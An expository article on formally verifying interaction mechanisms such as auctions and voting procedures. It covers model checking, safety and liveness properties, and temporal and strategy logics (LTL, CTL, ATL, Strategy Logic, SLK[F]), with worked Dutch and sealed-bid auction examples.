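# Formal verification of interaction mechanisms: checking every possible execution before deployment

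## Mechanisms, executions and checking before deployment

An interaction mechanism is a set of rules under which several parties act and produce an outcome. Examples include auctions, elections, schemes for sharing energy between households, and message protocols between computer programs. To formally verify a mechanism, designers turn its rules into a mathematical model, state exactly what the rules should guarantee, and use a computer to check whether the guarantee holds in every sequence of events the rules permit. They do this before deployment, when they can still correct a faulty rule just by editing it.

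"Mechanism" is a term from economics. Roughgarden's *How to Think About Mechanism Design* defines it as a protocol that interacts with participants and determines the solution to an optimization problem. The designer doesn't initially know some of the data for that problem, such as what each bidder would pay for a painting. Economists call this private information a participant's type. *Strategic Reasoning in Automated Mechanism Design* (Maubert, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2021) breaks a mechanism down into the actions open to each participant and the outcomes that follow. A participant may be a person, a firm or a program. Some mechanisms finish after everyone acts once, while others run for many rounds.

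### Two small mechanisms

Suppose Ann and Ben bid for a painting. Each writes down a bid of 100, 200 or 300 euros, and they hand in their bids in sealed envelopes at the same time. Whoever bids more gets the painting and pays the amount they bid.

A state of this mechanism consists of everything that affects what can happen next, which here means the bids submitted so far and the winner, if there is one. An execution is one complete sequence of states, from the start of the auction to its end. With three possible bids on each side, there are nine executions. The model is the mathematical description of all the states and the moves between them.

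A specification is a list of desired properties, precise enough for a program to evaluate, which in practice means logical formulas. For example, six of the nine executions satisfy the property "exactly one bidder gets the painting". In the other three, Ann and Ben bid the same amount, so neither bid is higher and nobody gets the painting. Each of those three is a counterexample, an execution that violates the specification, and shows the designer that the tie-break is missing. (Maubert and colleagues define a first-price auction with a fixed order among the bidders to break ties.) For some properties the counterexample is a strategy instead, such as a way of bidding that lets Ann gain from hiding what the painting is worth to her.

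The other example is an exchange of messages from a real design. *Model Checking Electronic Institutions* (Huget, Esteva and colleagues, 2002) describes how buyers enter a computerized version of the fish auction in Blanes, a town in Spain. A buyer sends a request with a login and password to a program called the buyer admitter, which accepts or denies it. After either answer, a new request can come in or the auction can close. If it closes, the admitter informs everyone and the exchange ends. The model has five states (start, request pending, accepted, denied, closed) and seven moves between them.

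This model has infinitely many executions, because the admitter can deny a buyer any number of times before the auction closes. A computer can still check them all, since each is a path through the same five states.

### Testing, monitoring, model checking and proof

Designers have four ways of gaining confidence in a mechanism. Testing means running it on chosen inputs and checking the results. A team that tests Ann and Ben's auction with bids of 1 and 3, then 3 and 2, then 2 and 1, sees it work all three times but never tests a tie. Monitoring begins after deployment. A runtime monitor checks the running system and reports or blocks violations, but only in the executions that occur.

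Model checking is the automatic, exhaustive method. A program explores every state the model can reach and decides whether the specification holds. Cadence Berkeley Labs (1998) explain in a tutorial for SMV, a checker for hardware designs, that the tool verifies every possible behaviour of the system, while testing with a simulator covers only the behaviour for the input the user supplies. According to *Using SPIN*, a guide to another widely used checker, the result is either a counterexample to the designer's claim or a demonstration that the claim is valid.

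In a machine-checked proof, a person develops a mathematical argument and a program called a theorem prover, or proof assistant, checks every step. One proof can cover any number of bidders and bids of any size. The drawback is the labour involved. Maubert and colleagues note that proof assistants use more expressive specification languages, but that verification is then no longer fully automatic.

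The results of both model checking and proof apply to the model. If the model of the auction has no move for an envelope lost in the post, neither method will show what happens when one is lost.

### Safety and liveness

Specifications contain two kinds of property that differ considerably in how they can be checked. A safety property states that something bad never happens, for instance that the painting never goes to two bidders. If a mechanism violates this property, a finite part of one execution, containing the bids and the two winners, is enough to show it.

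A liveness property states that something good eventually happens, for instance that the admission procedure in Blanes eventually closes. Only an infinite execution can refute this property, because after any finite number of denials the procedure might still close. The five-state model allows an infinite execution in which a buyer is denied and asks again forever, so the property fails in the model. The design may not be at fault, because the real auction closes by the clock and the model has no clock. The designer can add the assumption that closing time always comes, or settle for a weaker property, such as "every request gets an answer". The weaker property holds in the model because the only moves out of the pending state are acceptance and denial, and there is no move by which the admitter crashes or stops responding.

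Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, put the most basic property of each kind into exact form. He described a system by a set of states S, a relation R that links each state to its possible successors, and an initial state s₀. An execution is a sequence s₀, s₁, s₂, … in which R links each state to the next. A property p is *invariant* if it holds in every state that some execution can reach. To prove this it suffices to show that p holds in s₀ and that no move leads from a state with p to a state without it. *Eventuality* relates two conditions φ and ψ:

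for every time t₁ there is a time t₂ ≥ t₁ such that, if φ holds at t₁, then ψ holds at t₂.

Pnueli's examples come from computing. One invariance is that two programs are never both inside a section of code reserved for one at a time. One eventuality is that an operating system grants every request sooner or later. He also sorted properties by how many moments in time a formula has to mention. By his count, invariance needs one, eventuality needs two, and a rule of fair queueing, under which user B cannot get a resource ahead of user A who asked first, needs four.

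### From programs to mechanisms, 1977 to 2007

Pnueli turned to temporal logic, a language for statements about the order of events, because earlier work on correctness had dealt with programs that compute a result and stop. An operating system has no final result and should not halt. Temporal logic could describe such systems, but people still had to find the proofs. In the early 1980s, Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States, and Jean-Pierre Queille and Joseph Sifakis in France, independently started model checking by showing that a program can determine automatically whether a system with finitely many states satisfies a temporal logic statement.

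The components of these systems had no interests of their own. The logician Rohit Parikh took a step towards components that do with his dynamic game logic of 1985, which Enqvist and Goranko (2021), in *The temporal logic of goal assignments in concurrent multi-player games*, list first among the landmarks in logics for games. Parikh also coined the phrase "social software", which Endriss (2011), in *Logics for Social Choice*, explains as the programme of specifying and verifying procedures for collective decisions as engineers do for computer systems. Pauly (2005), in *Programming and Verifying Subgame-Perfect Mechanisms*, treats such procedures as actual programs, writing auctions, votes and price negotiations in a small ordinary programming language with one extra instruction that lets several participants choose values simultaneously. His negotiation program can end in a deal, end when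 one side walks out, or run forever, which is the same liveness problem as in the fish auction.

Around 2000 Marc Pauly, then in Amsterdam, developed Coalition Logic, a language for stating what groups of participants can achieve together. *Coalition Logic for Voting Procedures* (Nieland, 2002) illustrates it with a father who wants his three daughters to choose by majority between two women he might marry, so any two daughters must be able to secure either candidate. The daughters live abroad, and he wants to save on telephone calls. He can always do it in two calls by asking the first daughter which of her sisters to call and letting that sister decide. The more obvious procedure, calling two daughters and then the third if they disagree, can take three. With the two-call procedure, any two daughters who coordinate still get their way.

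The solution meets the specification that any two daughters can secure the outcome. This is weaker than requiring that the candidate whom two of them prefer wins. If the first daughter does not know which candidate each of her sisters prefers, she may name the sister who disagrees with the other two, and the minority candidate wins. Nieland remarks that the daughters may have to consult each other first, so that the father saves money at their expense. A checker will test whichever requirement the designer wrote down.

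Huget and colleagues' work on the fish auction was an early practical attempt at this kind of checking. They had been developing ISLANDER, a language and graphical editor for "electronic institutions", which set the roles, permitted messages and obligations of software agents that meet in, say, a marketplace. They aimed to find errors before engineers began building the institution's infrastructure. A prototype tool translated each procedure into the input language of SPIN and checked by default whether a participant could exit cleanly from every state of the procedure.

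SPIN checks whether a claim holds in every execution, but "can exit" requires only one execution in which someone exits. For each state, the tool therefore gave SPIN the opposite claim, that nobody ever exits once the procedure reaches that state, and counted a refutation as a success. The admission procedure has five states, so it needed five claims. The tool applied the same check to a ten-state shutdown procedure in which three staff programs may confirm in any order.

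This is useful but modest, because it shows only that an exit is possible, not that it is guaranteed. The admitter could still deny a buyer forever. The generated code also had only one agent moving through the diagram, because Huget and colleagues were checking the structure of the procedures and not yet the agents inside them. They left for later the question of whether a given set of agents obeys an institution's rules, along with properties such as "each bid must exceed the last". Viganò's *A Metamodel for Verifying Institutions* deals with checking powers and obligations. One of its examples is an auction whose rules give participants the power to bid but always forbid them to use it, so the auction functions even though every bid is a violation. Viganò argues for automation because nobody can foresee all the possible evolutions of a complex institution by hand.

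None of this work yet dealt with self-interest. *Logic for Automated Mechanism Design* (Wooldridge, Agotnes and colleagues, 2007) uses eBay as an example. An engineer can describe the site as a network of machines that exchange messages and check it for deadlock. But this description predicts little of what the participants will do if it leaves out that sellers want high prices and buyers want low ones. The usual temporal logics had the same gap, because their formulas could state that something will or may happen, but not that somebody can make it happen.

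Pauly and Michael Wooldridge had proposed a remedy in 2003, in *Logic for Mechanism Design: A Manifesto*. Computer scientists had by then built logics, chiefly alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), for reasoning about what a group of agents can bring about no matter what the other agents do. *Logic for Mechanism Design* proposed stating the requirements on a mechanism in such a logic and using existing model checkers to test candidate mechanisms against them. Its two case studies were voting procedures. It also recommended studying auctions, arguing that they are complex enough to show the value of formal verification and simple enough to keep it feasible.

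The manifesto, as quoted by Maubert and colleagues, acknowledged that the logics of the day were "still too close to their computer science origins" and represented players' preferences, strategies and equilibria inadequately. (In an equilibrium, roughly, no participant gains by changing course alone.) These notions are central to mechanism design, so the gap was serious. A designer could ask whether Ann has the power to secure the painting, but had no natural way to ask whether she does best by bidding what it is worth to her. The manifesto also left open whether a single standard logic would ever emerge.

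The 2007 progress report by Wooldridge and colleagues retells one of the early examples in full. Two people must choose between outcomes p and q. Together they should be able to obtain either outcome, but never both at once, and neither person should be able to impose an outcome alone. The proposed mechanism is a vote. If the two agree, their choice wins, and if they differ, the mechanism picks p or q in a way that neither controls. Wooldridge and colleagues wrote the requirements as seven formulas and the mechanism as three short program modules, one for each voter and one for the rules. The model checker MOCHA confirmed that the mechanism meets the requirements.

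This example has only six executions, so a reader can confirm the result on paper, but it is no evidence that the method works for large mechanisms. Writing the model was more informative, because it exposed a decision that nobody had noticed was open. The requirements did not specify whether each voter may see the other's vote. The modelling language required the model to specify this, and the code as written made the votes visible in principle.

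By 2007 the group had worked on three of the gaps in ATL. They added operators for what a participant knows, to handle hidden information such as a sealed bid. For properties that concern every possible group, such as "any majority can decide", plain ATL needs formulas that grow exponentially with the number of voters, so they introduced a restricted way of describing groups by their properties, which kept the formulas short. They also tried several notations for preferences, one of which could express Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem about voting, but judged that no entirely satisfactory way of representing preferences in such a logic existed. They were hopeful about the programme as a whole, but wrote that, by analogy with research on AI planning, they were probably "still living in the blocks world", the toy domain of stacked blocks used in early planning programs.

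## Writing a mechanism as states and moves

Pnueli's relation R links each state of a system to its possible successors, but it doesn't record who chooses among them. In the fish auction, two moves lead out of the state "request pending", and the diagram can't show that the admitter, not the buyer, picks between them. In *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman distinguish closed systems, whose behaviour depends only on their own state, from open systems, whose behaviour also depends on an environment. An auction is open from every bidder's point of view, since what Ann's bid achieves depends on Ben's. For open systems they propose the concurrent game structure, a model in which all participants choose an action simultaneously and their combined choices determine the next state.

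### The parts of a concurrent game structure

Maubert and colleagues use a version with numbers and hidden information. Besides the list of participants, it has six parts:

- V, a finite set of positions, which is their word for states.
- Acₐ, a finite set of actions for each participant a.
- δ, the transition function. It takes a position and one action from each participant and returns exactly one next position.
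- ℓ, the labels. They give the value, in each position, of every fact that a formula may mention, such as the current price. In the original version of Alur and colleagues a fact is either true or false. Here it can be any number from −1 (false) to 1 (true), so the modeller has to scale all sums of money to fit that range.
- V_ι, the set of initial positions.
- ∼ₐ, an observation relation for each participant. If v ∼ₐ v′, participant a cannot tell position v from position v′.

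Executions in such a structure are always infinite. A mechanism that has finished stays in its last position, because every combination of actions leads back to that position.

Maubert and colleagues count such a structure as a mechanism only if it meets five conditions. It must have one initial position for each combination of types, the types must never change, and each participant must know its own type. Every execution must reach a terminal position, and a label must mark exactly the terminal positions. The termination requirement excludes the fish auction's admission procedure and Pauly's negotiation program, both of which can run forever. A designer who doesn't yet know whether a procedure ends has to model it in the wider class of structures and check termination there first.

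### A Dutch auction in steps of one third

In a Dutch auction the price starts high and falls until somebody accepts it. Maubert and colleagues define the model for any number of bidders and any price step, and illustrate it with two bidders and a step of 1/3. Let the bidders be Ann and Ben again. The price can be 1, 2/3, 1/3 or 0, and in each round each bidder chooses to bid or wait. A position records the price, who has the painting, whether the auction is over, and each bidder's type, which is a number between 0 and 1 that measures what the painting is worth to that bidder. A bidder of type θ who wins at price p gains θ − p, and the loser gains nothing.

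While the auction is open, the transition function works as follows, with Ann first in the fixed order that breaks ties:

| Ann | Ben | Next position |
|---|---|---|
| wait | wait | open at the next lower price; if the price is already 0, over and unsold |
| bid | wait | sold to Ann at the current price |
| wait | bid | sold to Ben at the current price |
| bid | bid | sold to Ann at the current price |

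For one pair of types, the auction has 13 possible positions. It can be open at any of four prices, end in a sale to either bidder at any of those prices (eight positions), or end unsold at price 0. (The figure in the paper shows ten because it leaves out the two sales at price 0 and one of the two unsold positions at that price.) The notation allows 32 combinations of price, allocation and end marker, but 19 of them never occur. Those 19 include every combination in which both bidders get the painting, so the property "the painting never goes to two bidders" holds.

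There are nine executions, one for each way of ending, and none lasts more than four rounds. If each bidder can have type 1/3, 2/3 or 1, there are nine pairs of types, so there are nine initial positions and 9 × 13 = 117 positions in total.

The published definition contains an error. The end marker is −1 while the auction is open and 1 when it is over, but the formula for the initial positions sets it to 0. No position satisfies that formula, so the model has no initial positions and every claim about "all initial positions" is trivially true. The intended value is obviously −1, and a human reader corrects it without noticing. *Logiques pour la Représentation et la Conception d'Enchères* (Mittelmann, 2022) repeats the formula.

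### Positions that look the same

Ann sees the price, the allocation, whether the auction is over, and her own type, so two positions that differ only in Ben's type look the same to her. A strategy is a function from positions to actions, and an arbitrary function could assign bidding to one of these positions and waiting to the other. Ann couldn't follow that strategy because she can't tell which position she is in. The model therefore allows only uniform strategies, which assign the same action to positions the participant can't tell apart.

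Suppose the painting is worth 1 to Ann, and Ben always bids at the first price below his own value. He then bids at 2/3, 1/3 or 0, depending on his type. Ann can't see his type, so she has to settle on one price in advance. If she bids at 2/3, she is sure to win and gains 1/3. If she waits for 1/3, she may gain 2/3, but she loses the painting whenever Ben's type is 1. Since Ann wins ties, she would do best to bid at exactly the price where Ben does, but she would need to know his type. A checker that allowed this plan would wrongly find that she can always get the painting at Ben's price.

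The restriction removes most of the candidate strategies. With three types each, the model has 36 open positions, so there are 2³⁶ (about 69 billion) ways to assign bid or wait to them. Ann can distinguish only 12 situations (her three types times four prices), which leaves 2¹² = 4,096 uniform strategies.

When the observation relation is added to the model, the definition of a strategy has to change too. Jamroga and Ågotnes show this in *Constructive Knowledge* with a banker who sets the code of a safe to 0 or 1 and a robber who then types a digit. The safe opens if the digit is right, and otherwise the robber is locked in the vault. An earlier logic that combined ATL with knowledge could represent that the robber doesn't see the code, but every function from positions to actions still counted as a strategy. Under that definition, the robber could always open the safe with the plan "type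 0 if the code is 0, type 1 if it is 1".

Uniformity alone isn't enough either, because a participant may have a uniform strategy that works without knowing that it works. Once the banker has set the code to 23087, the plan "type 23087, whatever the situation" is uniform and succeeds, but the robber can't know that it will succeed. Similarly, when Ben's type is 2/3, "wait for 1/3, whatever Ben's type" is uniform and gives Ann the best possible result, but she would be guessing. Jamroga and Ågotnes therefore evaluate ability over a set of positions at once, and a participant can achieve something only if a single strategy succeeds from every position it considers possible.

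Strategies in the Dutch auction model depend only on the current position, not on the past. Bidders lose no information this way, because if the auction is still open at 1/3, both must have waited at 1 and at 2/3. In a series of auctions, however, Ann might learn about Ben from his earlier bids. Maubert and colleagues leave strategies with memory to future work.

### Choices the modeller makes

The Dutch auction model does not include the auctioneer as a participant. The transition function lowers the price and hands over the painting, so the auctioneer can't stop early, skip a price or ignore a bid. This suits a designer who controls and trusts the auction software. Belardinelli's *Model Checking Auctions as Artifact Systems* models ascending auctions of several items and makes the auctioneer a participant, who decides when to put an item up for sale and when to close the bidding. The auctioneer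 may also do nothing in any round, so bidding on an item can stay open forever unless the modeller adds an assumption to rule this out.

The bidders in Belardinelli's model follow a protocol in which a bid must exceed the highest bid of another bidder and must not exceed the bidder's own true value. One property he proposes to check is that no bid exceeds the bidder's true value. This follows directly from the protocol, so a positive answer confirms that the modeller wrote the protocol down correctly but is no evidence about how real bidders behave. In the Dutch auction model, a bidder who values the painting at 1/3 can bid 1 and lose 2/3, so whether anyone overpays depends on the strategies. It is reasonable to assume that programs the designer writes follow a protocol. The model should allow every other participant, including one as hard to predict as a language model, to take any action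 that the real system would accept.

A model usually divides time into rounds. In a saleroom, one of two shouted bids nearly always comes first, but in the model both fall in the same round and the tie-break rule determines which wins. Alur and colleagues also describe structures in which only one participant, picked by a fair scheduler, can act in each step. Two bids then never coincide, so the tie-break rule has no effect.

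Prices must come from a finite list, and the size of the step between them affects when bidders want to bid. With steps of one third, a bidder who values the painting at 2/3 gains nothing by bidding at 2/3 but gains 1/3 by winning one step later, and there is no price in between. A result for steps of one third may not hold for steps of one hundredth, where the same rules give 304 positions per pair of types instead of 13. The list of types must also be finite, an assumption that Mittelmann adopts from earlier work on automated mechanism design.

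Because δ returns exactly one next position, the model needs a separate way to represent chance. Herzig and Troquard (2006), in *Knowing How to Play*, mention the usual one, which is to add a participant called "nature" whose actions stand for whatever nobody controls. If a coin toss broke the ties between Ann and Ben, nature would choose the winner, and the check would cover both results of every toss. But it would treat a fair coin and a heavily biased one alike, since the model contains no probabilities. Maubert and colleagues likewise leave out probabilistic beliefs about other bidders' types. Their model can be used to determine what waiting earns Ann against each type of Ben, but not whether waiting pays on average.

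### Unbounded prices and programmed bidders

Some models avoid part of this simplification. Belardinelli allows any rational number as a price, so the auction has infinitely many states. Each participant's state is a small database with tables for base prices, bids, the status of items and, for a bidder, its private values. No algorithm can decide every question about such systems, but he proves that for a class that includes these auctions, checking a finite model gives the same answers as checking the infinite one. This works partly because the rules only compare prices with one another, so only their order matters. He can then state properties such as "every bidder can still raise its bid unless it has reached its true value" without choosing a price step.

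Belardinelli and Lomuscio, in *Abstraction-based Verification of Infinite-state Reactive Modules*, extend the approach to strategies. They divide each participant's variables into private ones and ones that everybody can read. Two states look the same to a participant when every variable it can read has the same value in both. The modeller therefore no longer has to write the observation relation by hand, where it would be easy to reveal a sealed bid by mistake. Their formulas can express manipulation and collusion in ascending and sealed-bid auctions. The language can compare two prices but has no subtraction, so it cannot directly express a gain such as θ − p, on which the incentives in the Dutch auction depend.

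*Model-Checking Auctions, Coalitions and Trust* (Webster, Dennis and Fisher, University of Liverpool, 2009) models the bidders in more detail, rather than the prices. Each bidder is a program with beliefs, goals and plans, and the checker runs the actual code through every order in which the programs can act. In the basic version, three bidders offer 100, 150 and 200, and the checker confirmed that the highest bidder eventually believes it has won. The bids are constants, and the auctioneer's program waits for all three and then notifies whoever bid 200, so the check establishes only that the messages arrive and the programs respond correctly in every order of events. It doesn't cover what a bidder would do if it could choose its bid.

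### Actions missing from the model

A check is exhaustive only over the actions in the model. Suppose the painting is worth 1 to both Ann and Ben in the Dutch auction. Then the seller receives at least 2/3 in every Nash equilibrium, meaning every pair of strategies where neither bidder can gain by changing strategy alone. If Ann got the painting for 1/3 or less, Ben would do better to bid one step earlier. If Ben got it for less than 1, Ann would do better to bid at the same price and win the tie. If nobody bid, either of them would gain by bidding at 1/3.

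Now suppose Ann pays Ben 1/3 to stay at home on the day of the auction. She waits until the price reaches 0 and takes the painting for nothing. After the payment, she is ahead by 2/3, compared with at most 1/3 in the equilibria. Ben gets 1/3 instead of nothing, and the seller gets nothing. The theorem about the model is still true, but the seller can no longer rely on it, because the only actions in the model are bid and wait.

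Webster and colleagues added a missing action of this kind to their model. In a second version of the auction, the bidder with 100 may ask the bidder with 150 to pool their money. Together they bid 250 and beat the bidder with 200, who was certain to win in the first version. The change increased the number of states for three bidders from 265 to 575, and the researchers had to rewrite the auctioneer's program so that it looked for a bid of 250.

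It is easier to overlook that one person may have two identities than to overlook a bribe, because the modeler lists the participants before defining anything else. In a model of an online vote with three voters, a checker may correctly confirm that no single voter can decide the result. But if the real site lets one person open two of the three accounts, that person holds a majority.

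## Stating the desired properties in logic

A model checker can only check properties written as formulas, and no logic can express every property. The temporal logics used for ordinary programs can state that an auction ends, but not that bidding honestly is in a bidder's interest. Researchers closed this gap in steps, adding a new kind of symbol each time.

### Order and possibility: LTL and CTL

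Linear temporal logic (LTL), which goes back to Pnueli's paper, describes one execution at a time. Its formulas combine facts, such as has(Ann) for "Ann has the painting", with the connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then) and four temporal operators:

- X φ: φ holds in the next state.
- F φ: φ holds now or in some later state.
- G φ: φ holds now and in every later state.
- φ U ψ: ψ holds now or later, and φ holds in every state before that.

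A model satisfies an LTL formula if all its executions do. "Every auction ends" becomes F over. A first attempt at "nobody sells the painting twice" is

G ¬(has(Ann) ∧ has(Ben))

or, read aloud, "always, it is not the case that Ann has the painting and Ben has it". This rules out two simultaneous owners. It permits an execution in which Ann gets the painting on Monday and the software hands it to Ben on Tuesday. To exclude that as well, the designer needs G (has(Ann) → G ¬has(Ben)), "once Ann has the painting, Ben never gets it", and the same formula with the names exchanged.

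The tutorial *Automated Verification of Multi-Agent Systems* (Dima and Jamroga, 2022) uses a similar pattern to state that a voter must not vote for one candidate and later for another. This property holds in the tutorial's small model of a voter and a coercer. The formula "the voter eventually votes" fails in that model because the voter can wait forever.

They also give a requirement that LTL cannot express, which is that the voter can vote and can also refrain. Since an LTL formula has to hold in every execution, F voted would make voting compulsory and G ¬voted would forbid it. Computation tree logic (CTL) puts a quantifier over executions in front of each temporal operator, either A ("in every execution from here") or E ("in some execution from here"). The requirement becomes

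EF voted ∧ EG ¬voted

CTL can express the property "in some execution the voter eventually votes, and in some execution the voter never does". It can also express the exit check in the fish auction directly, as AG EF exited, "from every reachable state, some execution leads to the exit". For the same check, Huget and colleagues had to give SPIN one negated claim per state.

### Probability

CTL separates the possible from the impossible, with nothing in between. Suppose bidders send their bids over a network that loses one message in a hundred. Then EF lost is true, and it stays true if each bidder's program sends the bid three times, although the chance of losing all three copies is one in a million if the losses are independent. Probabilistic CTL (PCTL) replaces the quantifier with a bound:

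P<0.00001 [F lost]

A property can also set a limit on a probability, such as "The probability that the bid eventually gets lost is below one in 100,000." Checking this requires a model that assigns a probability to every move that depends on chance. If the participants make choices too, the bound must hold whatever they choose. The result depends heavily on the probabilities the modeller enters. If messages get lost because the network is down for an hour, all three copies of the bid are lost together, and the true probability of losing the bid may be close to one in a hundred.

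### What a group can bring about: ATL

The formula EF elected(p) is true if candidate p wins in some execution, perhaps one in which every voter cooperates. It doesn't identify who can make this happen. In alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), Alur and colleagues replaced the quantifier over executions with one that names a coalition. With three voters and majority rule,

⟨⟨Ann, Ben⟩⟩ F elected(p)

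is true: "Ann and Ben have strategies that lead to the election of p, whatever the third voter does". ⟨⟨Ann⟩⟩ F elected(p) is false.

Small differences between ATL formulas can change what they guarantee. Dima and Jamroga formalize the freedom to vote as ⟨⟨i⟩⟩ F (voter i votes for some candidate) ∧ ⟨⟨i⟩⟩ G (voter i votes for nobody), and add a stronger variant that requires a separate strategy for each candidate. If a voter can abstain but can vote for only one of several candidates, the election satisfies the first formula but not the stronger variant. For privacy they give ¬⟨⟨system⟩⟩ F revealed, which means that the system has no strategy that is sure to reveal the vote. This is weaker than the LTL formula G ¬revealed, because some executions may still reveal the vote.

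ATL can't express another requirement, that a voter must be unable to convince the coercer that she voted a certain way, because this depends on what the coercer knows.

### Strategies with names: Strategy Logic

ATL can't express Nash equilibrium either, and neither can its more liberal version, ATL\* (Čermák, Lomuscio and colleagues, *MCMAS-SLK*, 2014). Testing whether Ann gains by departing from her strategy means comparing two executions in which Ben follows the same strategy, and ATL provides no way to hold his strategy fixed between them. Doing so requires explicit quantification over strategies, according to *Cooperative Concurrent Games* (2023).

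Krishnendu Chatterjee, Thomas Henzinger and Nir Piterman introduced such a logic for two players who take turns. Mogavero, Murano and colleagues (2011), in *Reasoning About Strategies*, generalized it to any number of participants who act at once. In their Strategy Logic, ∃x means "there is a strategy x", ∀x means "for every strategy x", and (a, x) assigns strategy x to participant a. The ATL formula about the election becomes

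∃x ∃y ∀z (Ann, x)(Ben, y)(Carl, z) F elected(p)

A designer can state a property such as "there are strategies x and y such that for every strategy z, if Ann follows x, Ben follows y and Carl follows z, then p eventually wins." The order of the quantifiers matters. In a sealed-bid auction, "for every strategy of Ben's, there is a strategy of Ann's that bids the same amount" is true, but "there is a strategy of Ann's that bids the same amount as every strategy of Ben's" is false. The designer can also state that two participants run the same bidding program by giving them the same strategy variable.

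Let Ag be the set of all participants, Ag₋ₐ everyone except a, and s a list with one strategy for each participant. If each participant has a goal that is either met or missed, s is a Nash equilibrium when

⋀ₐ ∀t [ (Ag₋ₐ, s₋ₐ)(a, t) goalₐ → (Ag, s) goalₐ ]

The large ⋀ₐ means "for every participant a". *Robust Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (2023) explains the formula as saying that if a participant would meet her goal by changing only her own strategy, she already meets it with her original one. Such goals are either met or not, which is too coarse for an auction. If Ann's goal is to get the painting for less than it is worth to her, paying 1/3 and paying 2/3 count as equally good.

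### Amounts and knowledge: SLK[F]

*Reasoning about Quality and Fuzziness of Strategic Behaviours* (Bouyer, Kupferman and colleagues, 2019) gives formulas a value between 0 and 1 instead of true or false. In one example, a system scores 2/3 for granting every request immediately and another 1/3 for maintaining the grant in the next step. Applied to equilibria, these values measure how much a participant could still gain by changing strategy. If Ann values the painting at 1, Ben values it at 1/3, and both bid their values in a first-price auction, Ann could gain 2/3 by bidding 1/3 instead, because she wins ties.

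Maubert and colleagues widened the range to −1 through 1 and added uniform strategies and knowledge. They named the result SLK[F], where K stands for knowledge and F for a set of functions that the designer may use in formulas. A formula gets its value as follows:

- A fact has the value of its label in the current position.
- φ ∧ ψ takes the smaller of the two values, φ ∨ ψ the larger, and ¬φ reverses the sign.
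- F φ takes the largest value of φ along the execution and G φ the smallest.
- ∃s takes the largest value over all uniform strategies of the participant concerned, and ∀s the smallest.
- Kₐ φ takes the smallest value of φ over all positions that a can't tell from the current one.
- Functions such as addition and subtraction work as usual within the range. A comparison such as x ≤ y has value 1 if it is true and −1 if it is false.

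Adding Kₐ to ATL lets us write the coercion requirement as ¬⟨⟨i⟩⟩ F Kₐ vote(i, 1), where a is the coercer. The formula means that voter i has no strategy that guarantees the coercer will know she voted for candidate 1.

### The formulas for mechanism design

A participant's gain is the value of what she receives minus what she pays:

utilₐ := vₐ(all, typeₐ) − payₐ

Here "all" is the allocation, and vₐ gives its value to a participant of the given type. The formulas for equilibria use the expression F(ter ∧ utilₐ), where ter is the label that marks final positions, ∧ takes the smaller of two values, and F takes the largest value on the execution. Before the end, ter is −1, so ter ∧ utilₐ is −1. At the end, ter is 1, so ter ∧ utilₐ is a's gain. The whole expression therefore equals a's final gain.

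**Nash equilibrium.** For every participant a and every alternative strategy t, switching to t while the others keep to s brings a no more than s does:

NE(s) := ⋀ₐ ∀t [ (Ag₋ₐ, s₋ₐ)(a, t) F(ter ∧ utilₐ) ≤ (Ag, s) F(ter ∧ utilₐ) ]

**Dominant strategy.** Here t is a full list of strategies, with tₐ as a's alternative and t₋ₐ as whatever the others do. Strategy sₐ is dominant if it brings a at least as much as any tₐ against every t₋ₐ:

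DS(sₐ, a) := ∀t [ (a, tₐ)(Ag₋ₐ, t₋ₐ) F(ter ∧ utilₐ) ≤ (a, sₐ)(Ag₋ₐ, t₋ₐ) F(ter ∧ utilₐ) ]

A dominant strategy equilibrium is a list in which every strategy is dominant: DSE(s) := ⋀ₐ DS(sₐ, a).

**Strategy-proofness** applies to mechanisms in which each participant's only action is to report a type. Let θ̂ₐ be participant a's strategy of reporting their true type. The mechanism is strategy-proof if DSE(θ̂) has value 1 in every initial position, that is, for every combination of types.

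The other properties concern the final position:

| Property | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Individual rationality | IR := ⋀ₐ 0 ≤ utilₐ | Nobody ends up worse off than by staying away. |
| Efficiency | Eff := Σₐ vₐ(all, typeₐ) = maxv(θ) | No other allocation has a higher total value, given the types θ. |
| Strong budget balance | SBB := 0 = Σₐ payₐ | The payments among the participants cancel out. |
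| Weak budget balance | WBB := 0 ≤ Σₐ payₐ | The mechanism never pays out more than it takes in. |

Maubert and colleagues evaluate these formulas in an equilibrium. They start from a social choice function f, a table that lists the desired allocation and payments for every combination of types. Let φf(θ) mean that the final position matches the table, let Eq be either NE or DSE, and let φ be one of the formulas above. The check is then

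∃s. Eq(s) ∧ (Ag, s) F(ter ∧ φf(θ) ∧ φ)

The intended property is that there is an equilibrium s such that, if everyone follows s, the mechanism ends in the desired outcome and φ holds there. The published formula omits the binding (Ag, s). Without it, nothing assigns the equilibrium strategies to the participants in the second half of the formula, so the final position may belong to a different execution.

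To give the seller a revenue guarantee, the computer scientists Jing Chen and Silvio Micali proposed a benchmark that depends on what the bidders know. The formula Kₐ max(type₁, …, typeₙ) gives the highest value that bidder a is certain somebody has, and the benchmark is the second highest of these numbers. Suppose Ann values the painting at 2/3, Ben values it at 1, and neither knows the other's value. Ann's number is 2/3 and Ben's is 1, so the benchmark is 2/3. If Ann learns Ben's value, her number rises to 1, and so does the benchmark. Chen and Micali designed a one-round mechanism whose equilibrium revenue is within a small margin of the benchmark. For mechanisms with several rounds, SLK[F] can express the guarantee relative to what bidders know just before the last round.

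SLK[F] has no probabilities. *(Logic-based) Automated Mechanism Design* (Mittelmann, Maubert and colleagues, 2024) uses Probabilistic Strategy Logic to express expected gains, including a bidder's expected gain when she knows her own type but only the probabilities of the others' types. In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, no participant can raise this expected gain by changing only their own strategy. Expected gains also determine whether Ann should wait in the Dutch auction. If Ben's three types are equally likely, waiting for the price of 1/3 earns her 4/9 on average, more than the certain 1/3 she gets by bidding at 2/3.

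### Sealed bids in steps of one third

The formula for strategy-proofness is simple enough to check by hand in a small auction. Ann and Ben each value a painting at 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1 and submit one sealed bid from the same list. The higher bid wins, and Ann wins ties.

In the first-price auction, the winner pays her own bid. Suppose the painting is worth 1 to Ann and Ben bids 1/3. If Ann bids her true value, she wins, pays 1 and gains 0. If she bids 2/3, she still wins and gains 1/3. This one comparison refutes strategy-proofness, so a checker can stop and return it as the counterexample.

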